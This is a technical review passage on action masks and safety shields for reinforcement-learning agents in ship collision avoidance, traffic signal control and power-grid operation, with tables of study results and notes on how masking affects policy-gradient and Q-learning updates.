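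The difference is probably because the Aachen verifier always predicted worst-case behavior from other traffic, while the ship verifier predicts that other ships will follow the rules and uses worst-case prediction only in emergencies. Ships also have plenty of room, and they turn and change speed so slowly that even the worst case leaves most of the sea free.

A vessel that fails to give way adds one violation to the count per encounter, but a stand-on vessel that wrongly turns adds one for every ten-second step. A wrong turn lasting a minute could therefore count six times, so 2.24 violations don't necessarily mean two separate mistakes.

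The rule-reward agent is also a fairly weak test of rewards, because its extra penalty doesn't measure whether the ship follows the formal rules. An agent can reduce this penalty by keeping its distance, even if it turns the wrong way.

### Switching the mask on after training

A cheaper approach would be to train an agent without a mask and add one before use. When Krasowski and Althoff did this, the plain and rule-reward agents had no collisions or violations, but their performance on the constructed tests collapsed:

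| Goal-reaching rate | No mask | Mask added after training | Trained with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, constructed tests | 86.8% | 44.0% | – |
| Rule-reward agent, constructed tests | 90.7% | 47.6% | – |
| Masked agent, constructed tests | – | – | 86.3% |
| Plain agent, recorded traffic | 83.1% | 78.3% | – |
| Rule-reward agent, recorded traffic | 84.7% | 82.4% | – |
| Masked agent, recorded traffic | – | – | 78.2% |

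The agent trained with the mask reached 86.3% of the goals, so the mask didn't make them unreachable. Krasowski and Althoff think the other agents reached fewer probably because the mask led them into states they had rarely or never seen in training. An agent that has learned to sail fairly directly to its goal has to make a wide turn, which leaves it well off its usual path with little experience of getting back. The other agents also needed the emergency controller in about 10% of steps, compared with 6% for the agent trained with the mask.

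The drop was only 2 to 5 points on the recorded traffic, a set of 49 encounters off the US coast in January 2019. These encounters were less dangerous. Even without a mask, the agents committed only about 0.8 violations per trip and collided in two of 490 tests (0.41%). The mask rarely forced them off their path, and the emergency controller acted in only about 2% of steps.

Training with the mask gave no measurable advantage on this traffic, since the small differences between the three masked results were not statistically significant. An agent trained without a mask may therefore be good enough if the mask will seldom intervene. But the mask matters most in dangerous encounters, and the agent needs to be trained with it for those encounters.

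### What the proof covers

Krasowski and Althoff prove that their statechart represents the formalised rules and that an agent obeys those rules if it takes only the actions the statechart allows. The proof covers two power-driven vessels on the open sea with no fixed obstacles. It assumes that the other ship's state is measured exactly and that none of the collision rules applies at the start.

The researchers observed no collisions in their tests but did not prove that collisions can't happen. The COLREGs require a last-minute manoeuvre to minimise the risk of collision but don't define what that means, so there was no precise requirement to prove. The researchers wrote three emergency manoeuvres themselves and counted carrying them out as compliance. The proof therefore guarantees only that the ship runs their emergency controller in an emergency.

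There is also no proof that the search always finds a legal turn in time under the ordinary rules. If the encounter is detected too late, an emergency may begin during the turn. Krasowski and Althoff tuned the distances and times by hand to prevent this, and they leave for future work a proof that the rules can always be satisfied. The tests suggest that their values work well for these encounters, but a different ship or speed range might need new ones.

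### Why three ships are a problem

Suppose one ship is overtaking the agent's ship while another approaches from the right. The agent must keep its course and speed for the overtaking ship but turn right to give way to the other. Every action breaks one of these duties, and Krasowski and Althoff point out that the COLREGs don't specify how to resolve the conflict.

Their ranking puts giving way above standing on, so a programmer could apply it here and let the ship turn. That might be sensible seamanship, but the priority would be the programmer's choice, and proving that the ship follows it wouldn't prove that the ship complies with the law. Krasowski and Althoff want regulators to extend the rules.

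*Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) uses safety filters, which correct a vessel's controls when it gets too close to danger. The filters eliminated collisions among several ships in situations the COLREGs don't cover. Adding behaviour based on the COLREGs made the encounters more efficient.

Ships that follow traffic rules can also avoid collisions in simulation without a guarantee that they will. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025) built simulated ships that react to one another according to the same formalised encounter rules. They tested 4,049 critical scenarios. When all the ships followed the model, none collided and about 97% reached their goals. Such traffic would be a useful next test for the masked agent, which has so far been tested only with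 ships that don't react to it.

### Can better training replace the mask?

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues tried to teach the rules for giving way without a mask (*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, 2025). Their agent loses reward whenever it breaks one of the formalised rules, which makes this a fairer test of rewards than the distance-based penalty. During training, a search program looks for encounters in which the current agent breaks a rule, and the agent practises on them. The other ship must obey the rules in these encounters, so any violation is the agent's fault.

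They compared this method with ordinary training on random encounters. The ranges cover three versions of the search program:

| Result on random encounters | Ordinary training | Training on found violations |
|---|---|---|
| Complied, all tests | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% |
| Complied, tests where a rule applied | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Reached the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |

Ordinary training scores almost perfectly in the first row because an agent automatically complies when no rule applies. In the tests where the agent had to give way, it failed more than a fifth of the time. The new training halved that failure rate, but the agent also reached its goal much less often. In encounters that the search had designed to cause violations, compliance where a rule applied rose from 35.9% to about 72%.

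Even with this much better training, the agent broke the rules in about one in ten ordinary encounters where they applied. Its goal-reaching rates aren't directly comparable with the masked agent's, because the tasks differ and this agent controls acceleration and turning continuously. But the results give no reason to think rewards are an easier way to achieve compliance. Müller and colleagues suggest combining the trained agent with a safeguard, for example by extending the 2024 mask to continuous actions.

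### Ship masks that leave out the collision rules

Other recent masks for ships enforce simpler conditions. In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose among 18 headings in crowded coastal waters. Their mask removes headings that lead too close to the coast or that would lead to a collision within a few steps if the ship sailed straight and other vessels kept their speed. It contains no right-of-way rules.

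| Method | Success near the coast | Success entering a port |
|---|---|---|
| Masked agent | 93% | 90% |
| Agent rewarded for following the COLREGs | 83% | 77% |
| Agent rewarded for avoiding collision courses | 77% | 47% |
| Collision-avoidance program without learning | 70% | 67% |

The masked agent did best in both places, but each method seems, from the percentages, to have had only about 30 runs in each place. If so, the masked agent's ten-point lead over the next-best agent near the coast amounts to three runs. The study also doesn't report how often the masked agent broke the COLREGs, which a ship could do in these tests without colliding, for example by turning left where the rules require a right turn.

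The mask also assumes that the ship changes direction instantly, whereas a real ship takes time to turn. Cui and colleagues tested the system on a 17-ton vessel. The full version avoided collisions, but a version whose network had no memory of earlier moments steered erratically and collided despite the mask. Krasowski and Althoff's verifier accounts for the turning delay better because it simulates the whole turn.

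In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2025) masked the actions of an agent that plans long routes through the Gulf of St. Lawrence. They divided the water into 8,687 hexagons of about 36 square kilometres each. At each step, the agent picks a neighbouring hexagon and one of five speeds, and the mask blocks moves onto land or straight back.

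The masked agent's average reward was 68, compared with −1,557 without the mask. The gap is mostly due to the scoring, since an invalid move ends the trip with a penalty of 1,900. The rewards show that the unmasked agent kept making invalid moves, but they don't measure collisions with other ships, which the simulation leaves out.

### Traffic signals

Krasowski and Althoff note that verifiers are usually tailored to one application, and a mask for traffic signals is quite different from one for ships. The signal rules concern only the lights and how long each has been on, both of which the controller knows exactly, so the mask doesn't need to predict what anyone else will do.

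In *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Sabatelli (2022) trained an agent to control a simulated junction in Lemgo, Germany, during the afternoon rush hour. The agent's eight actions are signal phases, which are fixed combinations of red and green lights. For example, phase 3 gives green to cars from the east and west, phase 7 gives green to cars from the north and south, and phase 1 turns every light red.

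The list itself prevents fully conflicting greens, because no phase contains them. Some partial conflicts remain, such as a left-turning car that has to wait for oncoming traffic. The mask then controls the order and timing of the phases. It uses a graph in which each arrow is a permitted change, and checks the recent phases and their durations before it allows one. These are two of its rules:

- The lights can't go straight from phase 3 to phase 7. They must first stay all red for several seconds so that cars can clear the junction.
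- A phase with green for pedestrians must last at least ten seconds before the pedestrian light can change, so that people have time to cross.

A second mask blocks signal sequences that are legal but would annoy or confuse drivers. The unmasked agent sometimes ended the east–west green, turned all the lights red, and then gave east–west traffic green again because more cars had arrived. North–south drivers saw the other side stop but still had to wait. The second mask forbids this sequence, and the agent can take only actions that both masks allow.

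Müller and Sabatelli compared the masks with a shield that rejects an illegal request and normally keeps the current phase. They trained five agents for each arrangement. The table shows the averages for the three best, with waiting times that are the longest in each lane or at each crossing, averaged over the junction:

| Measure | Shield | Safety mask | Both masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue of cars | 55.0 m | 51.3 m | 53.5 m |
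| Longest wait for cars | 62.2 s | 53.3 s | 58.4 s |
| Time for a car to cross | 53.1 s | 50.5 s | 51.4 s |
| Longest wait for pedestrians | 14.1 s | 18.7 s | 14.8 s |

The longest wait for cars was 14% shorter with the safety mask than with the shield. Two of the five shielded agents got stuck with poor strategies, while none of the ten masked agents did. The averages exclude those two agents, so the mask's real advantage was larger.

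Pedestrians waited a third longer with the safety mask than with the shield. The reward gives a car's wait four times the weight of a pedestrian's, and the masked agent exploited this better. A designer who thinks this is unfair could change the weights or add a maximum pedestrian wait to the mask.

Adding the second mask erased about half of the improvement in car waiting times, although it also brought pedestrian waits almost back to the shield's level. Whether the second mask is worthwhile depends on how much the forbidden sequence bothers drivers. Müller and Sabatelli cite research linking driver stress to safety, but they didn't measure stress in their test.

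### Later signal controllers

Masks of this kind are now a common way to add ordinary signal rules to a learning agent. *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) both use the ring-barrier layout, which has two groups of four phases. One phase from each group is active at a time. Only eight of the 16 possible pairs are compatible, and these are the agent's actions. The barrier divides the pairs into two sets, and both active phases must end before a pair from the other set can begin.

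In the 2025 study, the mask makes the agent keep the current phase during a minimum green or while the lights are changing. The 2026 study gives masked actions a very low score before the network turns scores into probabilities, so the probability of choosing them is practically zero.

A mask can also coordinate several junctions. In *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025), a separate program sets which phases each junction may use, and the local agent chooses among them. The agent can then respond to queues at its junction without disrupting the plan for the whole road.

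*Using Petri Nets as an Integrated Constraint Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2024) builds the rules into a Petri net, a diagram in which moving tokens determine which steps are possible next. *A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (2025) instead uses penalties with adjustable weights to discourage unrealistic signal timing. Penalties are reasonable for preferences that can occasionally give way to heavy traffic. A mask is better for a minimum green time or an all-red interval, because checking these rules takes only a clock and a list of permitted changes.

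## What have masks and shields achieved in power systems?

In simulations of small power systems, verifiers that allow for every disturbance within stated limits have kept generators stable and batteries sufficiently charged. One study simulated three generators, and another a single household. The results for switching power lines are weaker. A shield published in 2026 checks only one step ahead, and lines still became overloaded when its author tested it with forced outages.

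A grid is harder to protect than a set of traffic lights, because the flow on a power line depends on the rest of the network, the weather and what customers switch on.

### What grid operators have to guarantee

Current heats a power line, making it expand and sag. Each line therefore has a thermal limit, and its line loading is the flow divided by this limit. If the loading exceeds 1, the line is overloaded, and protective equipment may disconnect it.

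Voltage must stay close to its nominal value at every node of the grid. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that allows a deviation of 5%. Frequency shows whether supply matches demand, because generators slow down when customers draw more power than the turbines supply. North American operators generally keep frequency within 0.1 hertz of the nominal 60 hertz, according to *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2021).

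The grid must also survive the loss of any one component, which engineers call the N−1 rule. Suppose three identical lines supply a town that uses 150 MW, and each line can carry 100 MW. Each carries 50 MW, a loading of 0.5. If lightning disconnects one, the other two carry 75 MW each and the town keeps its power. Running the town on only two lines would respect every thermal limit, at a loading of 0.75, but break the N−1 rule, because losing one would raise the other's loading to 1.5.

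Some of these limits are stricter than others. Su and colleagues count the balance of supply and demand, equipment limits, storage capacity, and some voltage and stability limits as hard constraints. Operators may allow certain lines and voltages to exceed their limits briefly. Su and colleagues also explain that shielding a grid is difficult because the next state of the whole grid must be acceptable, and the equations that determine it are nonlinear. Limits on the action itself, such as a generator's maximum output, are easy to enforce.

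### Switching lines in Grid2Op

Much of the research on switching uses Grid2Op, the simulator behind the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. At each step, the agent receives the line loadings, generator outputs, demand and grid layout. It can disconnect or reconnect lines, change the output of generators, or rearrange a substation, where lines, generators and customers connect to shared conductors called busbars. Electricity divides among all available paths, so rearranging a substation can reduce the load on a line without changing generation.

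The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of connections at a substation. If the substation has two busbars, each of its n connections can go to either one. Swapping the two busbars changes nothing, so there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ distinct arrangements. A substation with six connections has 32, and one with twelve has 2,048. Allowing the agent to change two substations at once adds more combinations.

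Grid2Op's built-in rules reduce this number. By default, an agent may change only one substation and one line per step, and competitions usually add a waiting time before it can switch the same equipment again. If an action is illegal, the simulator does nothing instead. This works like a shield with a fixed fallback, except that it checks only whether an action is legal, and a legal action can still black out the grid.

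Competition agents have typically shortened the list of actions further before training, keeping perhaps a few hundred that relieved overloads in earlier simulations. Many also leave the grid alone until a line approaches its limit, then simulate the remaining actions before choosing one. Shortening the list makes learning manageable, but it removes the same actions in every state, so it isn't action masking. It could also remove an action that is useless on ordinary days but is the only remedy for a rare fault.

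### A shield that looks one step ahead

The shield in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) checks actions with the simulator. When the policy proposes an action, the shield simulates the next step and approves the action if the highest line loading is within the threshold. Otherwise, it substitutes another action. Malik describes the result as a "runtime invariant", meaning a condition that holds at every step regardless of how good the policy is.

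The paper describes the shield differently in its main text and appendix. In the main text, the threshold is typically 1.0, and the shield searches a short list for the approved action that changes the fewest controls from the proposal. In the appendix, the threshold is 0.98 and the fallback is always to do nothing. The appendix also restricts the agent to doing nothing or disconnecting a single line, while the main text includes reconnections and changes in generation. Doing nothing is dangerous if the grid is already heading for an overload, and the procedure in the appendix doesn't check the fallback.

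Malik also built a two-level agent, in which a high-level policy picks from a predefined set of switching actions considered safe and the shield then checks the choice. All the policies learned by PPO on a small grid called Case14. These are the results on that grid, from 30 episodes of normal operation and 20 with forced line outages. Each episode lasted at most 200 steps:

| Test | Agent | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Interventions per episode |
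|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Policy alone | 164.3 | 0.92 | – |
| Normal | Policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Normal | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not reported |
| Outage | Policy alone | 50.4 | 1.21 | – |
| Outage | Policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Outage | Two-level agent with shield | 200.0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield helped the single-level policy, which survived 23 steps longer in normal operation and three times as long after an outage. But the random agent is a better test of the invariant because, by the induction argument, a sound verifier protects any policy, even one that acts at random. Yet the random agent's 30 episodes fell short of the limit by 2,937 steps in total. Since a single episode can fall short by at most 200 steps, at least 15 ended early. By the same arithmetic, at least two episodes ended early even with the trained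 policy behind the shield.

The example of the town with three lines suggests a reason. If the agent disconnects one line, the loading of the other two rises to 0.75, which passes a one-step check. But if demand later exceeds 200 MW, both remaining lines are overloaded, although three lines could have carried 300 MW. An agent that can only disconnect lines, as in Malik's appendix, cannot reconnect the third, so like the car approaching the wall, it ends up in a state where none of its actions helps.

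After forced outages, peak loading averaged 1.14 with the shield, so lines were overloaded while the shield was running. The outages alone can hardly explain this, because the two-level agent faced the same kind of outage and its peak loading averaged only 0.85.

That agent's shield intervened only five times in 4,000 steps (20 episodes), so the agent's impressive improvement must come mostly from the high-level policy and its preselected actions. Malik doesn't report how the two-level agent handled outages without the shield, so the shield's own contribution is unknown.

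### The test on a larger grid

Malik then moved the agents to a larger grid with 59 lines, from a 2021 competition, without retraining them:

| Agent on the larger grid | Steps survived | Average peak line loading | Interventions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level policy alone | 200 | 0.88 | – |
| Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Two-level agent without shield | 200 | 0.98 | – |
| Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

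Malik concludes that the two-level design with a shield generalises to grids it has never seen. The table doesn't support this, because every agent reached the time limit, including the plain policy that had failed quickly after outages on the small grid. The plain policy's peak loading was almost the same as the full system's. These averages apparently come from only five episodes, the paper's default, so a difference of 0.01 isn't meaningful. The test was too easy to separate the agents, and a comparison with an agent that never acts would have shown how easy it was.

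Malik also doesn't explain how a policy trained on the small grid chooses among the lines of a larger one. A neural network normally has a fixed number of inputs and outputs.

A one-step check therefore doesn't justify calling safety an invariant. The shield doesn't check whether a safe action will exist at the next step, and it predicts a single outcome although Malik's model of the grid includes random disturbances. Malik leaves predicting several steps ahead to future work, particularly for overloads that spread with a delay. The shield still seems worthwhile as a filter against obviously bad switching actions, since it takes little computation and the weaker policy lasted much longer with it.

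### Frequency control with a proof

Most of the stronger guarantees concern continuous controls, such as the power a battery feeds into the grid. Of the 47 studies that Krasowski and colleagues surveyed, six deal with power systems, and four of those use projection.

Tabas and Zhang protect an agent that steadies the grid's frequency by adjusting batteries, wind turbines or solar plants. They start by computing an invariant set S, a region of states that a simple linear controller can keep the system inside forever, whatever disturbances occur within stated limits. The agent may then take any action u from the set

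Ω(x) = { u : Ax + Bu + Ed lies in S for every permitted disturbance d }.

Here x is the current state, and the matrices A, B and E describe how the state, the action and the disturbance affect the next state. Like Malik's, the check covers only one step, but the induction works because S contains only states from which the system can stay safe.

In an invented example with a single generator and a battery, the frequency deviation x must stay between −0.1 and 0.1 Hz. The battery can supply or absorb up to 5 MW, and u is the power it supplies in MW, negative when it absorbs. The next deviation is 0.9x + 0.01u, plus or minus a disturbance of up to 0.02 Hz. If the frequency is now 0.08 Hz too high, the battery can safely supply at most 0.8 MW, because 0.072 + 0.008 + 0.02 = 0.1. It can safely absorb the full 5 MW, so the safe actions run from −5 to 0.8 MW.

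The agent's network outputs a number between −1 and 1, which a formula called the gauge map converts into a safe action in megawatts. The map starts from the linear controller's action, say −1.6 MW. An output of 0.5 moves the action halfway to the upper limit, to −0.4 MW, and an output of −0.5 moves it halfway to the lower limit, to −3.3 MW. With several batteries, the network's output sets both the direction of the move and the fraction of the distance to cover to the edge of the safe set.

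Like the rescaling mask for cruise control, the gauge map turns different network outputs into different actions and lets the network reach every safe action. It also takes very little computation because it uses a formula, whereas projection requires solving an optimisation problem at every step.

The survey by Krasowski and colleagues lists this method under action masking in its table of applications, although its text says that masking existed only for discrete actions. The table is right in substance, because the method applies the restriction before the agent's choice takes effect and the agent can't express an unsafe action, even though no actions are removed from a list. The survey's own mask for continuous actions is less flexible, since it needs the safe set to be a box with the same centre as the full range of actions.

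Tabas and Zhang tested the method on a simulated grid with nine nodes, three generators, three controllable power sources and three varying loads. The agent acted every 0.05 seconds. The reported limit was 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) on the rotor angle, which measures how far a generator has moved ahead of or behind its normal position. The agent never exceeded this limit in training or testing. An agent with only a penalty exceeded it early in training, learned to stay within it, then exceeded it again in testing when new disturbances occurred.

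The protected agent also had lower operating costs than the linear controller in the test runs, which all began from the same state. In principle, the best policy of this form can't do worse than the linear controller, because an output of zero reproduces that controller's action.

The proof requires a linear model, but real grids are nonlinear. Tabas and Zhang suggest treating the difference as an extra disturbance. This is sound if the assumed disturbance is large enough, but it makes the safe set smaller. Their simulation appears to use the same linear equations as the proof, so it doesn't test this step. They also leave changes in the grid's layout to future work, so the guarantee doesn't cover the loss of a line.

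### Voltage limits as averages

Voltage control shows how a limit can lose its strictness when researchers turn it into a learning problem. In the study with the 5% band, the cost at each moment is the sum over all nodes of

max(|v − 1| − 0.05, 0),

where v is the voltage divided by its nominal value. Nodes at 0.97 and 1.02 add nothing, and a node at 0.93 adds 0.02. The agent learns to keep this cost down by a weighted penalty. Su and colleagues therefore class the limit as soft.

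Other studies limit the total or average cost over time. Suppose a node spends one hour of the day at 0.90 and the rest within the band. Its average cost is 0.05/24, or about 0.002, so it would satisfy an average limit of 0.005 despite an hour of low voltage. This may be acceptable where operators allow brief deviations, but reporting it as "no violation" would be misleading.

Su and colleagues list projection, shielding and safety layers among the methods that can strictly enforce such limits. *Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (2021) builds projection into the policy network, so the agent learns with it in place.

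### Keeping enough energy for a power cut

*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff, 2022) addresses a version of the N−1 rule. The system is a house with solar panels, two batteries and a connection to the public grid. Every minute, the agent decides how much power to store, buy or sell. The house must always be able to run for an hour if the grid connection fails.

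The verifier computes the necessary charge by working backwards from the end of the hour, when any charge within the batteries' limits is acceptable. It finds the charges within those limits from which the batteries could have reached that range in one minute while covering the predicted demand without the grid. It repeats this step for all 60 minutes, and the final set contains the charges that are safe now.

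Suppose the house is expected to use, throughout the hour, 2 kW more than its panels produce. The two batteries must always hold at least 0.68 kWh in total, and they lose 2% of the energy they deliver, so they need about 2.7 kWh at the start of the hour. If the agent proposes selling enough power to take the charge below this level, a projection replaces that action with the nearest one that keeps the reserve.

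Eichelbeck and colleagues compared this with a baseline agent whose shield enforced only the ordinary limits on power and charge, and which had to pay a penalty for falling below the reserve. They also tried switching off the reserve check for the agent that had trained with it. These are the results over 50 simulated days:

| Agent | Largest shortfall in the reserve | Average daily cost compared with the baseline |
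|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with the reserve check | 0.00000006 kWh | +7.3% |
| Trained with the check, tested without it | 0.40 kWh | +6.2% |
| Baseline with a penalty | 0.67 kWh | 0% |

The tiny shortfall in the first row is a rounding error in the optimisation program, but a shortfall of 0.67 kWh would have left the example house without power for about 20 minutes. Removing the check saves only about 1%, so most of the extra cost comes from the cautious behaviour the agent learned in training. The slowest check took 0.23 seconds, which is fast enough for decisions once a minute.

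Paying 7% more for an hour of backup seems reasonable for a hospital, though a household might prefer the lower bill. The designer can change the trade-off by planning for a shorter outage.

The guarantee covers only energy. The model leaves out line losses, voltage and the power-flow equations, and the team measured stored energy but reported no simulated power cut. A real house must also keep its own voltage and frequency stable from the moment it loses its grid connection. The reserve also depends on forecasts, which the team made by adding limited noise to real measurements. If demand exceeds the assumed range, the batteries can run out early.

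### Matching heat to demand

In *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (2022), Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning agent to control a simulated site that supplies heat and electricity. The site has wind and solar power, a gas boiler, a heat pump, a plant that produces heat and electricity together, a heat store and a battery. Every 15 minutes, the agent sets the output of the controllable units to keep energy costs low.

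The verifier predicts how much heat the proposed settings would produce and approves the action if this is within 15% of demand. Ceusters and colleagues acknowledge that this tolerance is fairly high but say that it keeps the computation small. They also assume that the electricity connection is large enough for any flow, so no electrical limit can be violated.

They tried two responses to a rejected action. SafeFallback switches to a simple rule in which the combined plant supplies the heat within its operating range and the boiler covers the rest. GiveSafe makes the agent pay a penalty and propose again until an action passes. They compared both with an earlier projection method called OptLayer. Performance combines energy cost and missed heat demand, with the trained agent that had no check set at 100%:

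| Method | Performance before training | Performance after | Heat mismatch before | Heat mismatch after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 35.5% | 100% | 146.0% | 21.0% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

The clearest benefit is at the start of training. An untrained agent with SafeFallback performs almost as well as a fully trained agent without a check, because the fallback rule accounts for most of its performance. An agent without the check needed almost two and a half simulated years to reach that level.

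OptLayer started slightly above the tolerance because its projection used simpler, linear approximations of the equipment. The other figures stay within 15%, but they are totals of the mismatch over a test week, so they don't show whether every 15-minute step was within the tolerance.

With SafeFallback, the heat mismatch increased during training from 7.0% to 10.1%. Producing heat costs money, so an agent learns to supply somewhat less than customers need, to the extent that the tolerance and the penalty for missed demand make this worthwhile. A trained agent is therefore likely to operate near the edge of what the verifier permits.

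Errors in the verifier are more serious when the agent can learn to exploit them. Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023), in *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, found that their agents operated the system at its limits and exploited the remaining errors in the constraint model. Even an average error of 4% in the heat store's predicted output can matter, because the agent receives more reward when the verifier overestimates the heat supply.

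The follow-up combines the two kinds of correction. If an approved action lies close to the proposal, the shield substitutes it, and otherwise it uses the fallback rule. A second version also trains a small neural network to correct the constraint model as data comes in. This raised final performance from 103.2% to 104.9%, but the heat mismatch stayed about the same, at 6.5% compared with 6.2% without the network. The more accurate constraint model saved money without making the supply more reliable. It was also slower, taking 1.9 seconds per decision instead of 0.3, though this hardly matters when decisions are 15 minutes apart.

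An electrical limit can be broken in much less than 15 minutes, however. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (2024) uses the follow-up's shield in a home energy system and repeats the check every five seconds with new measurements, while the energy manager still updates its plan every 15 minutes.

### What "no violation" covers

The studies can all report safe operation, but they enforce different parts of what a grid operator has to guarantee:

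| Study | Line loading | Voltage | Frequency and rotor angle | Loss of a component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik | Checked one step ahead | Not checked | Not checked | Tested but not enforced |
| Tabas and Zhang | Not checked | Not checked | Enforced for limited disturbances | Not covered |
| Eichelbeck and colleagues | Power limit at the grid connection only | Not checked | Not checked | Enough energy for an hour without the grid |
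| Ceusters and colleagues, both studies | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not covered |

The permitted error also varies widely. Eichelbeck and colleagues can attribute their largest shortfall to rounding, while an agent in the first study by Ceusters and colleagues could miss 10% of the heat demand and still count as safe. That tolerance might be acceptable for heating, because buildings cool slowly, but it would be far too large for grid frequency, where 10% is 6 hertz, 60 times the deviation North American operators generally allow.

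None of these verifiers tests each action against the loss of every line, as the N−1 rule would require of a switching agent. On the 59-line grid, this would take 59 more simulations per action. That is probably feasible for a shield that checks only the agent's chosen action, but a mask over thousands of substation arrangements would need hundreds of thousands of simulations at every step.

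## Does restricting the actions help or harm learning?

A mask helps an agent learn when it removes actions that achieve nothing, but can harm learning when it also removes good ones. In a strategy game, masked agents reached the full score on maps where agents trained with penalties scored almost nothing. In a driving simulator, masking steering actions increased the number of training steps the agent needed by 46%. Agents trained with a mask can also come to depend on it.

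### Policy gradients with a mask

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO adjust the action probabilities directly. The network gives each action a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. After an action leads to a good return, the algorithm raises that action's score and lowers the others. For a return of 1, the chosen action's score rises in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that action's probability, and each other action's score falls in proportion to its own probability.

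In the motorway example from the first section, the verifier rejected "change left" and "accelerate". If the car keeps its lane and earns a return of 1, the scores change as follows:

| Action | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | +0.70 | +0.33 |
| Change left | −0.40 | 0 |
| Change right | −0.10 | −0.22 |
| Accelerate | −0.15 | 0 |
| Brake | −0.05 | −0.11 |

Masked actions have zero probability, so this update does not change their scores. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove that the update is a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In any state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a large negative constant. Both operations are differentiable, which is all the standard policy gradient theorem requires.

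The mask has to be applied when updating the policy as well as when choosing actions. Huang and Ontañón also tried choosing from the masked probabilities but updating as if every action had been available. On their largest map, this agent needed 49% of its training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for the agent that applied the mask in both steps. The policy of the agent with unmasked updates also changed much more sharply between updates.

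### Q-learning with a mask

In Q-learning, after the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates its estimate Q(s, a) of the action's value by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount on future rewards. Krasowski and colleagues explain that a mask limits the maximum to the actions a′ that the verifier approves in s′. Random exploration also draws only from these actions.

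Suppose a car keeps its lane and earns a reward of 1. The current estimate for that action is 10, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. In the next state, the estimates are 20 for changing left, 12 for keeping the lane and 8 for braking, but a van is alongside, so the verifier rejects the lane change.

- **Without the mask**, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, and the estimate rises to 14.5.
- **With the mask**, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.8, and the estimate rises to 10.9.

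If a programmer masks unavailable actions when the agent chooses an action, but not when the Q-learning update takes the maximum over next actions, the update can include the value of a lane change the car can't make. In a table of values, this error would persist, because the car never changes to the left lane in that state and so never corrects its estimate of that action.

### What to learn from when a shield intervenes

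With a shield, the action the agent proposes may differ from the one the car carries out, so the designer has to decide which one the agent learns from. Suppose the agent proposes changing left, the shield brakes instead, and the car earns 0.2 points for that step. With an invented penalty of 1 point for an intervention, these are the four options that Krasowski and colleagues describe:

| The agent learns from | What it records |
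|---|---|
| The proposed action | Change left: 0.2 |
| The executed action | Brake: 0.2 |
| The proposed action with a penalty | Change left: −0.8 |
| Both | Change left: −0.8, and brake: 0.2 |

The first option treats the shield as part of the environment. A rejected lane change then earns the same reward as braking, so the agent has little incentive to stop proposing it.

The second option records what the car did, but PPO is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy. With the braking shield from the first section, the data would contain braking twelve times as often as the policy chose it. A deep Q-network is less affected because it can learn from actions that another program selected.

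The penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid interventions. Krasowski and colleagues warn that it may need careful tuning, since an agent can learn to avoid the penalty in ways that neglect the task.

### A benchmark with a pendulum and a drone

Krasowski and colleagues tested these options on balancing a pendulum upright and on holding a simulated drone at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used five algorithm variants, two with discrete actions (a deep Q-network and one version of PPO) and three with continuous actions. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds.

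All the protected agents stayed safe. On the drone task, averaged over the five variants, replacing rejected actions with random approved ones earned more reward than projection or masking. For replacement and projection, adding a penalty gave the fewest interventions and the highest reward, which was also higher than the average for the unprotected agents.

The results for discrete PPO are the most relevant here. They come from test flights with the trained agents, and a reward closer to zero is better:

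| Protection | Learns from | Reward | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | Proposed action | −0.13 | 2% |
| Random replacement | Proposed action with penalty | −0.11 | 0% |
| Random replacement | Executed action | −0.42 | 82% |
| Random replacement | Both | −0.38 | 32% |
| Fixed fallback | Proposed action | −0.34 | 41% |
| Fixed fallback | Proposed action with penalty | −0.19 | 1% |
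| Mask | Chosen action | −0.25 | – |

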